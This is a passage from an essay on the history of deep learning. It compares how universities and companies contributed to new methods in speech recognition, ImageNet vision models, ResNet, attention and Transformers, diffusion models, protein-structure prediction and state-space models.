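The neural network replaced only the Gaussian mixture. It took in a frame together with its neighbours, often eleven frames in all, and produced a probability for every state. The hidden Markov model needed the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, which Bayes' rule provides:

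p(sound | state) = p(state | sound) × p(sound) / p(state)

Because p(sound) is the same for every state, the program can ignore it and divide the network's output by how common the state is. Suppose the network gives a frame a 50% chance of being silence, which makes up 40% of the recorded audio, and a 30% chance of being part of a certain vowel, which makes up 1%. The scores are 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 for silence and 0.3 / 0.01 = 30 for the vowel, so the frame is much better evidence for the vowel.

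Since the rest of the recogniser stayed the same, a company could test the new method by replacing one component, the Gaussian mixture, with a neural network. To train the network, researchers needed to know which state each frame belonged to, and they got those labels from the existing system, which had been refined over decades. In experiments on Microsoft's Bing voice search, a more accurate existing system produced better labels and hence a better network.

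### From Toronto to Microsoft, Google and IBM

The method's first notable result came on TIMIT, a small benchmark of recorded sentences. Researchers presented it in 2009 at a workshop that Li Deng and Dong Yu of Microsoft had organised with Hinton, according to *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* by Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury. The network had up to eight hidden layers between its input and output. It did only slightly better than the best single competing model, a "hidden trajectory model" that Deng and his colleagues had developed.

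Researchers at Microsoft compared the errors of Deng's model with those of a neural network and found that they were very different. They took this as a reason to study networks further, although Deng could have gone on improving his own model. The company's laboratory therefore moved towards a rival approach before the results made this necessary.

Researchers carried the method between institutions. George Dahl of the University of Toronto worked with Yu, Deng and Alex Acero of Microsoft on the system for Bing voice search, the first success with a large vocabulary. Microsoft then applied the same training recipe to Switchboard, a public benchmark of telephone conversations. Google and IBM ran their own tests. In 2012 the Toronto group and the three companies published a joint review, which compared the old and new systems on five tasks. Most scores are word error rates, meaning the number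 of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, as a percentage of the words spoken.

| Task | Company | Hours of training speech for the network | Old system's error | Error with the deep network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switchboard | Microsoft | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Broadcast news | IBM | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | Microsoft | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
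| Google voice input | Google | 5,870 | 16.0% (trained on far more speech) | 12.3% |
| YouTube | Google | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

The network made fewer errors than the older systems in every comparison, but the margin varied widely. It made about a third fewer errors on Switchboard and only 7% fewer on broadcast news. On Switchboard, an older system needed 2,000 hours of training speech and several passes over each recording to match the network's accuracy with 309 hours and a single pass.

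Hinton and colleagues also report results for intermediate versions on a second Switchboard test set, which help to separate the effect of the new approach from that of the refinements. The old system had an error rate of 23.6%. A network with one wide hidden layer and a single frame as input did worse, at 26.0%. Adding neighbouring frames to the input reduced the error to 22.4%. A network with seven hidden layers and the same number of weights reached 17.1%. Better labels and the removal of small weights then reduced the error to 16.1%. Most of the gain came with depth, whose value the sceptics had doubted. The figures also show why a researcher who had tried a shallow network in the 1990s might have given up.

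Deng and colleagues admit that the original recipe rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses" and that training was too slow for anyone to establish which parts mattered. By 2013 they could list ten things researchers had since learned about it. Networks worked better on less processed sound and learned faster with rectified linear units. Convolution helped a good deal when researchers applied it across frequency, because it allowed for differences between speakers' vocal tracts, although it had disappointed them when they applied it across time.

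This was ordinary refinement, and universities did it as well as companies. Deng and colleagues selected five papers for a conference session on the latest improvements, one each from Google, Microsoft, IBM, the University of Toronto and the University of Montreal. Google, which owned a large cluster of machines, contributed a way to spread training over such a cluster. Toronto worked on rectified units and on "dropout", a technique for preventing memorisation, and Montreal worked on networks that process sequences.

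### What AlexNet changed

The change was more abrupt in computer vision. ImageNet's annual competition gave every team the same 1.2 million labelled images. No team entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and only one did in 2012, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). The 2012 entry was AlexNet, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at Toronto. The competition's usual measure counted an error when the correct label was not among a system's five best guesses. By that measure, AlexNet got 15.3% of the test images wrong and the runner-up got 26.2% wrong.

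AlexNet learned its features from the pixels, whereas the runner-up averaged several classifiers that used hand-designed statistical summaries of the image. AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 60 million weights. The Toronto team trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were designed for video games. The network didn't fit in one card's memory, so the team split each layer evenly between the two cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers.

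Several other choices made the training practical. The team considered rectified linear units the most important. In a small test, a network with these units reached a given training error six times faster than one with conventional units. To prevent the network from memorising the training images, they also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies. They used dropout too, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at every training step, so no unit can rely on particular others.

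The headline figure slightly overstates the difference between the methods, because it came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger ImageNet collection. Five networks that used only the competition's images had an error rate of 16.4%, and one alone had 18.2%, still 8 percentage points better than the runner-up's combination of classifiers. The individual refinements that the team measured had small effects compared with using a large, deep network at all. The error rate fell by 1.2 points when the network was split over two graphics cards, by another 1.2 with a method of rescaling the units' outputs, and by 0.3 with a change in how layers summarised neighbouring values.

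Most of the techniques in AlexNet were old, and it wasn't the first convolutional network to do well on graphics processors. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, a response to the *Nature* review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, objects that Dan Ciresan and colleagues had already used such networks in 2011 to beat people at a visual recognition task. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite that group and describe AlexNet's design as somewhat similar.

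AlexNet convinced people when the earlier work had not because it succeeded on ImageNet, a dataset built by Fei-Fei Li's group that was large enough to train a deep network and respected enough for the result to matter. The former sceptic remembers telling Hinton that computer-vision researchers would want results on the real-world datasets they used themselves. They regarded some of the small collections that neural-network researchers favoured as "toy datasets". Krizhevsky and colleagues call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". Much of the credit for the change of method should therefore go to people who created data, who don't fit easily into either group, those who rethink methods or those who refine them.

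### The improvements that followed

By 2014 nearly every team in the competition used deep learning. Error rates fell quickly, and company laboratories had most of the best results.

| Date | System | Laboratory | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | AlexNet | University of Toronto | 15.3% |
| 2014 | VGG (second place) | University of Oxford | 7.3% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Google, with two university co-authors | 6.7% |
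| February 2015 | Network with modified rectified units | Microsoft | 4.94% |
| February 2015 | Successor to GoogLeNet | Google | 4.82% |
| Late 2015 | ResNet | Microsoft | 3.57% |

The two February results, listed in *Deep Image* (2015), came outside the annual competition. The VGG figure is from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained person's error at about 5%. The organisers changed some of the object categories before 2013, but they argue in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that the scores are comparable because the number of categories and images stayed the same.

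Refinement reduced error rates more than the original break did. AlexNet made about two-fifths fewer errors than the runner-up, and the next three years of work cut AlexNet's errors by more than three-quarters. But the later gains all built on AlexNet's approach, and work on hand-designed features had never produced comparable gains. Error rates therefore don't show how much credit belongs to the new approach and how much to the improvements it made possible.

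GoogLeNet is an example of refinement. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) looked for a better network design within a fixed computing budget. Their network had 22 layers. Each of its main building blocks ran filters of several sizes side by side, after compressing the data to limit the arithmetic. It needed only about a twelfth as many weights as AlexNet, according to *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019). Google trained it on its distributed computing system, but the improvement also came from careful design. VGG finished only 0.6 points behind, so a university group could still nearly match Google two years after AlexNet.

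### Was ResNet a rethinking?

ResNet is harder to classify. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), written by four researchers at Microsoft Research, starts from the observation that deeper networks are more difficult to train. Extra layers should do no harm, since they could copy their input, but in practice a stack of ordinary layers does not easily learn to do this.

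A residual network adds the input of a small group of layers to the group's output. If x is the input and F(x) is what the layers compute, an ordinary network passes on F(x), and a residual network passes on F(x) + x. The layers have to learn only the difference, or "residual", between the desired output and the input. If the desired output is the same as the input, F(x) can be zero.

The addition also helps training. For a single number x, the slope of F(x) + x is the slope of F plus 1. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes together, so fifty ordinary steps with a slope of 0.9 would leave only about half a percent of the error signal. With the shortcut, a step whose layers contribute almost nothing has a slope close to 1 and passes the signal on nearly intact. He and colleagues trained networks of up to 152 layers, eight times as deep as VGG but with less computation.

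Judged by which community had to change its approach, ResNet was a refinement, though an unusually inventive one. It kept the convolutions, backpropagation, the dataset and the definition of success, so researchers could adopt it without giving up what they already knew. Adopting AlexNet, by contrast, had required specialists in hand-designed features to give up what they knew. ResNet's design could also be called a new idea about what a layer is for. *Representation Learning on Large and Small Data* (2017) describes it as a "re-parameterizing" of the learning between layers, and says it gives the network no explicit advantage in what it can represent.

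If ResNet counts as a rethinking, then one of the most important rethinkings of the period came from a company, Microsoft. Schmidhuber, one of the long-standing academic believers in deep learning, was pursuing the same refinement at about the same time. Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber published "Training very deep networks" in 2015. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), a follow-up paper by the ResNet team, cites it.

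### Who was slow to change

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) looks beyond the researchers described so far, who turned out to be right, to the rest of the field. It traces the 20-year careers of more than 5,000 scientists who published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, between 2003 and 2012. On average, these scientists had been active for over a decade by 2013, the year Bao and colleagues give for the start of the shift to deep learning.

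They measured persistence by comparing the text of each scientist's papers in a given year with that of the scientist's earlier papers, on a scale from 0 (least similar) to 100 (most similar). They measured productivity as the number of papers a scientist had at the two conferences in a year, and impact as a paper's citation rank, also from 0 to 100, among all papers at the same conference that year.

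The analysis compares each scientist with their own record in other years, so fixed traits such as talent don't affect the comparison. It also adjusts for the calendar year, the scientist's previous performance, and the number, familiarity and standing of co-authors. Measuring persistence requires both earlier and current papers, so the main estimates for impact are based on about 2,700 of the scientists.

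Before 2013, persistence had no detectable relation to impact. Afterwards, a persistence score 10 points higher was associated with a citation rank 1.77 percentile points lower. This effect was modest, and all the measured factors together explained only about 3% of the variation in impact. The same 10-point difference was also associated with about 0.23 more papers a year before 2013 and 0.28 more afterwards, so staying with familiar work was a reasonable choice for scientists whose universities judged them by how many papers they published.

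Bao and colleagues conclude that previously successful scientists and established teams adapted more slowly. Their estimates support this much better for output than for influence. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about 3 more points of persistence, but a citation rank 10 points higher was associated with only 0.15 more. The result for output may partly reflect the method, because averages over larger sets of papers tend to be more alike. Still, it is consistent with March's argument that growing skill in one method makes people reluctant to try another.

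The persistent scientists' impact may have fallen even if their work didn't get worse. Bao and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the penalty to the popularity of deep-learning topics, but they can't tell how much of the rest comes from reviewers' tastes and how much from differences in quality. They also examine only papers published at ICML and NeurIPS, and both conferences were changing. LeCun, Bengio and others founded ICLR, a deep-learning conference, in 2013, and in the years after, the topics at ICML and NeurIPS moved steadily closer to those at ICLR.

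The study does not separate university and company scientists, so it can't show which group adapted faster. But most of the people in it probably worked at universities, given that companies still wrote only about a fifth of NeurIPS papers in 2020. Academic researchers also did much of the reviewing that kept neural networks out of the main conferences. Universities supported a few researchers who believed in neural networks, but they employed far more who were free to join them and chose not to.

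Computer-vision researchers changed their minds quickly once they had evidence. The former sceptic attended the workshop where the Toronto team presented AlexNet and remembers doubts about whether the result was fragile and whether the method would work for tasks other than labelling whole images. Sceptics and believers both tested these doubts in their laboratories. Within a year or two, Ross Girshick and others had adapted AlexNet to find individual objects within a picture, with record results on another respected benchmark.

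### What one case can establish about causes

This history shows that companies can pioneer a method, as Bell Labs did, and that researchers with academic freedom don't always use it, since most were sceptical of deep learning. It's much harder to tell from this one case why events went as they did, because several conditions changed at once. Between 2006 and 2012, researchers gained faster graphics processors, a far larger set of labelled images and better ways to start training.

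Lack of compute cannot explain why the Toronto group rethought computer vision, since their approach needed more computing than the one it replaced. It didn't stop them either, because two graphics cards were enough. This may be the biggest difference between 2012 and later years, when the decisive experiments became far more expensive.

Conferences and reviewers were discouraging work on neural networks, so anyone who wanted an easy publication had reason to avoid them. Ordinary academic incentives therefore don't explain well why some researchers persisted. Control rights, meaning the freedom to choose what to work on, better explain how an unpopular minority could survive. Hinton had a permanent post and a funder that didn't insist on quick results. But thousands of other academics had similar freedom, so the explanation must also include personal factors, such as Hinton's conviction that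 the brain must learn in broadly the same way as neural networks.

The companies' later lead is also hard to interpret, because they hired some of the academics behind the change, including Hinton and LeCun. When a former academic improves a network at a company, the improvement might be due to the company's computers, its management or the person it hired, and the history of ImageNet records isn't enough to determine which.

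This section covers deep learning because it is famous, so it leaves out the unfashionable programmes that universities supported for twenty years without result and the promising ones that companies closed early. In 2005, most machine-learning researchers would have counted neural networks among the university failures.

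## Where later changes of method came from: four histories

By 2014 neural networks were the accepted approach in speech recognition and computer vision, so the next changes of method took place within deep learning. The published record of four of these changes is detailed enough to compare who first published the new method, how much computing it took, who got the best results with it, and how large each step was.

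### Attention in machine translation

In 2014 the standard translation programs were "phrase-based". They assembled a translation from fragments, using many components that engineers tuned separately. Several groups, including one at Google and one at the University of Montreal, had just begun to train a single neural network for the whole task. Half of the network, the encoder, was a recurrent network, which processed the source sentence one word at a time and updated a list of numbers after each word. The other half, the decoder, produced the translation from the final list. That list had the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and translations of long sentences were poor.

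Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed-length list was a bottleneck. Their network keeps a separate list for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, it gives every source word a score for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the lists:

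weight of a source word = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all source words

If three source words score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network learns the scoring during training, without anyone labeling which French word matches which English one. Researchers call this mechanism attention.

The team tested it on 3,003 English news sentences. BLEU, the usual score, measures how closely a translation's wording matches that of a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

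| English-to-French system | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, sentences with no unknown words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network without attention | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Network with attention | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Network with attention, trained longer | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses (phrase-based) | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Attention added about nine points to the translation score for the same training time, which showed where the earlier networks had been going wrong. The phrase-based system still did better overall in attention's first year, largely because the networks' vocabularies were limited to 30,000 words in each language. It was also trained on an extra 418 million words of text.

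The experiments needed little computing power. Each network trained on a single graphics processor, for 111 hours in the main run and 252 hours in the longer one. Canadian public bodies, including CIFAR, supported the research and the computing. This fits the common view well, although the work drew on earlier research from both industry and academia. Google researchers had helped to develop the encoder-decoder design that the Montreal researchers modified, and Alex Graves at Toronto had used a similar mechanism in 2013 to generate handwriting. Graves's version could only move forwards through the text, a serious limitation when translating between languages with different word orders.

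Academics also did some of the first refining. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) compared attention over all the source words with attention over only a few at a time. The Stanford team gained 5.0 BLEU points over networks without attention, and a combination of its models set an English-to-German record of 25.9, one point above the previous best. But companies soon overtook the universities, and by 2017 the systems that researchers had to beat came from Google, DeepMind (which Google owned), Facebook and Baidu.

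### The Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) removed the recurrent network altogether. Six of the eight researchers listed Google as their employer. Aidan Gomez listed the University of Toronto and Illia Polosukhin named no employer, but both did the work while at Google.

Their network, the Transformer, represents each word or word fragment as 512 numbers. From these it computes three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query by the keys of all the words to get scores, converts the scores into weights as the Montreal network did, and uses the weights to average the values. Each layer does this eight times in parallel, so it can track several relations between words at once. A separate signal marks each word's position, since nothing else in the design records word order.

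A recurrent network can't start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. During training, a Transformer can process every word in a sentence at the same time, which suits graphics processors. Its attention layers also need less arithmetic than recurrent layers for short texts. If a sentence has n words and each word is represented by d numbers, the arithmetic grows with n² × d in an attention layer and n × d² in a recurrent layer. For 30 words and 512 numbers per word, the attention layer does roughly a seventeenth of the work. For 10,000 words it does about twenty times as much, which later motivated some of the proposed replacements.

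| English-to-German system | Laboratory | BLEU | Training operations (billion billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GNMT, several models combined | Google | 26.30 | 180 |
| ConvS2S, several models combined | Facebook | 26.36 | 77 |
| Transformer, base version | Google | 27.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big version | Google | 28.4 | 23 |

The big version beat the best earlier result by two points with less than a third of the computing. The improvement in French was much smaller, with a score of 41.8 against 41.29 for the best combination of older models. The base version scored 38.1 in French, below several competing models.

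The Transformer is the strongest case in these histories of a rethinking inside a firm. Many groups had spent years improving recurrent networks, including Google's own translation team, which had put one into service only in 2016. March argued that growing skill in one method shuts out others, which would lead us to expect Google to keep refining recurrent networks. The new design kept attention, the split between encoder and decoder, and the residual connections that Microsoft had introduced in ResNet, but it dropped recurrence, the component that specialists in recurrent networks knew best.

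Equipment alone doesn't explain why this happened at a company. The big version trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors, which a well-funded university group could have bought. But the whole project cost more than the final run. According to the paper's note on contributions, Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants", and two other team members replaced the software, which greatly sped up the research. Vaswani and colleagues give no total cost for those experiments.

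According to the same footnote, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention and started the effort to test the idea. This suggests that he had real authority over his choice of project, which the economic theory allows for in firms whose managers leave researchers alone. But a footnote is weak evidence of how Google managed its researchers. The theory also allows for radical methods that are close to a product, and Google already had a translation product.

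### Diffusion models for images

Until about 2020, the leading way to generate images was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Montreal introduced in 2014. A GAN trains one network to produce images and another to distinguish them from real ones. The two networks compete, which makes training hard to keep stable.

A diffusion model works differently. Training begins with real images, to which a program adds random noise in many small steps until nothing else remains. A network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. For a single pixel, the noisy version is

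noisy value = √a × original value + √(1 − a) × noise

where a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over the steps. Suppose a is 0.64, the original value is 0.5 and the noise is −1. The noisy value is then 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network, given the whole noisy image, correctly estimates this pixel's noise as −1, the program can recover (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. Early in the process the estimates are rough, which is why generation takes many steps.

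Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published the idea in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), borrowing from the physics of systems that drift towards disorder. The US Office of Naval Research, private foundations and the educational charity Khan Academy funded them, though none of these needed an image generator. For several years, few people followed the idea up.

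In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, also at Stanford, developed a closely related method, in which they trained a network to estimate which small change would make a noisy image more like real data. Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley then produced images of competitive quality in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). They found that the mathematically exact training objective was better for compressing images, while a simplified one gave better samples.

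Researchers usually measure the quality of generated images by the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. An image-recognition network summarises the generated images and the real ones, and the FID measures how far apart the two sets of summaries are, so lower is better. Scores are comparable only on the same dataset. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels square, and the ImageNet results below are for images 256 pixels square.

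| Date | Researchers | Laboratory | Dataset | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Song and Ermon | Stanford | CIFAR-10 | 25.32 |
| 2020 | Ho, Jain and Abbeel | Berkeley | CIFAR-10 | 3.17 |
| 2021 | Dhariwal and Nichol | OpenAI | ImageNet | 4.59 |
| 2021 | Rombach and colleagues | Munich and Heidelberg, with the start-up Runway | ImageNet | 3.60 |

The Berkeley score was measured by comparing the samples with the training images, which was normal practice at the time. Against the test images it was 5.24. Even against the training images, the result was barely ahead of the best comparable GAN, from the chip company Nvidia, which scored 3.26. Nvidia had therefore refined the old approach to almost the same level when Berkeley showed that a different one could work.

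In the 2021 paper "Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis", Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI improved the network's design and used a second network to steer each step towards the desired kind of object. Their score of 4.59 beat the 6.95 of the best GAN, which came from DeepMind. Google had meanwhile hired Sohl-Dickstein and Ho, and in 2022 OpenAI and Google both released results from large systems that turned written descriptions into pictures.

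Yet the biggest single fall in the table, from 25.32 to 3.17, was between results from two universities. If that counts as refinement of the 2015 idea, academics did the most productive refining. Google lent the Berkeley group the chips through a programme for outside researchers, though the model for small images needed only one eight-core unit for about eleven hours.

Robin Rombach and colleagues then modified the method to need much less computation. Earlier diffusion models worked on every pixel, and the group reported that training the strongest ones took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single processor. Their "latent diffusion" first trains a network to compress and rebuild images, then runs the diffusion on the compressed version. In Stable Diffusion, the best-known model of this type, a 512-by-512-pixel image with three colour values per pixel shrinks from 786,432 numbers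 to 16,384. The start-up Stability AI paid for the large training run and released the model in August 2022.

The image history fits the common view best, because universities supplied the replacement and companies built the largest systems with it. Latent diffusion is an exception, because it improved an accepted method and was measured against the last version, yet it came mainly from academics who had little computing power and so had good reason to economise.

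### Protein structure before DeepMind

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or "residues", that folds into a particular shape. Working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have given teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes are known but unpublished, and compared the shapes the teams predict with the real ones.

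CASP's main score, GDT_TS, is the average of the percentages of residues that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A prediction with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of residues within those distances scores 70. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, by members of the 2020 assessment team, scores around 20 are largely random.

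The academic advance that ended a decade of stagnation used evolutionary evidence to infer which residues touch in a folded protein. When two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Researchers can therefore line up thousands of sequences of the same protein from related species and look for positions that change together. *Starting at Go* dates the turn to such statistical methods to around 2010, when it was becoming clear that simulating the physics would not be accurate enough.

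Jinbo Xu's group at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, an academic institute despite its name, brought in deep learning. In *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) treated the table of which residues touch as an image and predicted it with residual networks, which Microsoft had developed for photographs. An academic group thus used a company's refinement in computer vision to break with earlier methods in biology. Among the strongest predictions for residues far apart in the chain, 47% were correct, compared with 30% for the winner of the 2014 contest and 21% for a leading method based on evolution alone.

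Xu next predicted distances. "Touching or not" puts 4 and 7 ångströms in the same class, but a table of distances nearly determines a protein's shape. *Distance-based Protein Folding Powered by Deep Learning* (Xu, 2018) sorted the distances into 25 ranges and used a standard program to build the structure from the predictions. The method found the right overall fold for 21 of 37 hard proteins from the 2016 contest, compared with 11 for the best group in that contest. Once the input data were ready, folding all 37 took four hours on a single computer with 20 processors.

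### The two AlphaFolds

DeepMind first entered the contest in 2018. Its system, AlphaFold, also used a residual network to predict distances from evolutionary patterns. According to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, three entrants in that contest moved from predicting contacts to predicting distances: Xu's, AlphaFold and an academic program called DMPfold.

AlphaFold differed in how it used the predictions. Xu's method reduced each range of possible distances to a lower and an upper limit, whereas AlphaFold kept the full set of probabilities. It turned them into a smooth function that is lowest where the structure fits them best, then adjusted the structure step by step to lower the function's value. The organisers rank teams by a total, over all the proteins, of how many standard deviations each prediction is above the average entry. *Before and after AlphaFold2*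 reports that in the hardest category AlphaFold's total was 52.8 and the runner-up's was 36.6.

Academics disagreed about how new this was. Yiran Chen of Duke University told the technology news site Synced that many colleagues saw it as only a new application of existing techniques. *3 = 1 + 2* (2023) traces AlphaFold's way of building structures to academic work nearly ten years older, some of it by the same research group. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard researcher who had competed that year, gave DeepMind more credit. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, a blog post written just after the contest, AlQuraishi estimated that DeepMind had made about two contests' worth of progress in one, half through good ideas and half through engineering.

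*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 system, AlphaFold2, as entirely redesigned. AlphaFold2 dropped the precalculated statistics about pairs of residues and applied attention to the aligned sequences. It also predicted atom positions directly, so training could adjust every part of the network to reduce errors in the final structure. It then fed its output back into the network to refine it over several rounds.

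Half of AlphaFold2's protein backbone predictions in the 2020 contest were within 0.96 ångströms of the true structure, by the team's measure, compared with 2.8 for the next best entrant. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. AlQuraishi's account of the contest, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, gives AlphaFold2 a median accuracy score (GDT_TS) of 92.4 and the best prediction for 88 of 97 proteins. He had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. Other teams were improving too, but their best scores on moderately difficult proteins were typically about 75, compared with around 90 for AlphaFold2, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*.

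AlphaFold2 had academic precursors. AlQuraishi and, separately, John Ingraham and colleagues had already built networks that predicted structure directly from sequence, but neither was competitive. AlQuraishi thinks the field's nearest equivalent to an "ImageNet moment" was the 2016 paper from Xu's group, the first to show that deep learning made a real difference. On that reading, DeepMind's break with existing methods was the second, after one made in academia. DeepMind also abandoned a system that had just won, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms only refine the methods they already have.

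### Why the academic groups fell behind

AlQuraishi's two posts are unusually useful evidence about causes because he was a competitor with nothing to gain by praising DeepMind. They are still one person's view from outside the company.

In his 2018 post, AlQuraishi calls the result an indictment of academic science. DeepMind had about ten people on the problem, while academia had perhaps a few hundred, with decades of accumulated expertise. He blames secrecy first. Because the contest took place every two years, groups kept their discoveries to themselves until the results came out. In 2018 Xu had the better distance predictions, and Yang Zhang's group, which came second, had the better folding program. AlQuraishi thinks combining the two might have rivalled AlphaFold, but nobody could try it in time.

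He also points to a lack of engineers in university laboratories, which rarely employ well-paid software specialists. Much of AlphaFold's success probably came from training large networks efficiently. The DeepMind team tried and discarded more complicated methods before it settled, halfway through the contest, on a simple way of folding proteins. A small group with slow software could have had the same idea but never reached the point of testing it.

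By 2020 AlQuraishi put more weight on organisation. He named the researchers' talent first and acknowledged the computing power, about 128 of Google's specialised chips for several weeks. He also noted that DeepMind's researchers had few administrative duties, stayed in the same job for years and worked towards one goal. Students and postdoctoral researchers, by contrast, leave every few years and need results under their own names.

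This is close to the control-rights explanation, but in the model of Aghion and colleagues, a firm uses its authority to keep scientists on the current line of work. At DeepMind, unexpectedly, a directed team replaced its own method. It could do so because CASP had fixed the goal and the score, leaving only the method open. AlQuraishi similarly writes that DeepMind's approach is "great for answering questions but not for asking them". A company may be good at replacing methods without being good at choosing new problems, though both are forms of fundamental rethinking.

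A commercial motive was not enough by itself to make companies research new methods. AlQuraishi's harshest criticism is of the drug companies, which had far more reason than Google to care about proteins but did almost no research on methods for predicting their structures. Unlike most firms in the field, DeepMind was willing to pay for a large team with no product in sight.

AlQuraishi also sees a drawback to the speed. If the work had taken ten years across many laboratories, researchers would have published more of the intermediate ideas, including some that might have helped with other problems. He still would not give up AlphaFold2 for those ideas.

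University groups recovered quickly once they knew what was possible. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021) describes a network from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington that approached AlphaFold2's accuracy, using ideas related to those DeepMind had presented at the contest. In the 2024 contest, academics were refining the company's method. *Boosting AlphaFold Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction through MSA Engineering* (Liu, Neupane and Cheng, 2025) describes how a University of Missouri team beat a standard version of AlphaFold3 by improving the sequence data going into AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3, generating many candidate structures and selecting among them. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) reports that AlphaFold3 did slightly better than AlphaFold2 on groups of proteins, but that the difference disappeared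 when users generated very large numbers of predictions with AlphaFold2. In this case a company provided the new approach and universities improved it step by step, which reverses the usual roles.

### State-space models as an alternative to the Transformer

The Transformer has had challengers since its cost on long texts became a problem. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the work of comparing every word with every other. A state-space model avoids the comparisons by keeping a summary of fixed size, the "state", and updating it after each word:

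new state = a × old state + contribution of the new word

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old information fades. After ten more words, about 90% of a word's contribution remains if *a* is 0.99, but only about 0.1% if *a* is 0.5. Earlier models of this type used the same *a* for every word, so an important name faded as quickly as a filler word.

Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao of Princeton removed that restriction in *Mamba* (2023), building on Gu's earlier work with others at Stanford. Their network uses each word to calculate how to update the state, and therefore what to keep. The computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Gu and Dao reported that Mamba equalled or beat strong Transformers on language, audio and genetic sequences, and that their language model of about 3 billion weights matched Transformers twice its size.

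Mamba may not be entirely a fundamental rethinking. Adopting it would require Transformer specialists to give up attention, but *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes it as closely related to recurrent networks, the approach that the Transformer had displaced. Both inventors listed universities on the Mamba paper, but Dao was also chief scientist at the company Together AI, and Gu had co-founded a start-up, Cartesia.

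Testing an alternative also took far more computation than before. The largest Mamba model trained on 300 billion words and word fragments. By Epoch's rule of thumb, that takes around 5,000 billion billion operations, about 200 times as many as the big Transformer of 2017. The model was still small by commercial standards, because companies were already training models with more than 100 billion weights. Academics could show that the design was promising, but not that it would still work at the size that mattered to its likely users.

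Companies took over that part. The Israeli firm AI21 Labs released a large model with Mamba layers in March 2024, and Tencent followed in 2025. Some of IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025, have nine Mamba layers for every attention layer. Nvidia's Nemotron 3, introduced in December 2025 with larger versions planned for 2026, also mixes the two. All of these models keep some attention layers because a fixed-size summary is bad at retrieving exact details from far back in a text. So far, state-space models have supplemented the Transformer rather than replaced it. The leading laboratories do not publish the designs of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell how much those models use state-space layers.

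### The four histories compared

| Change of method | First published by | Computing for the first strong result | Who carried it further | Size of the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language: attention | Montreal, 2014 | 1 graphics processor, 5 to 11 days | Stanford, then companies | 8.9 BLEU points over the same network without it |
| Language: Transformer | Google, 2017 | 8 graphics processors, 3.5 days | Google and other companies | 2.0 points over the best earlier system (German) |
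| Images: diffusion | Stanford, 2015 and 2019 | One 8-core Google unit, about 11 hours (Berkeley, 2020) | OpenAI, Google, Munich | FID from 25.32 to 3.17 between 2019 and 2020 |
| Proteins: deep learning on evolutionary data | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, 2016 | Not reported | DeepMind, 2018 | 47% of long-range contacts correct, up from 30% |
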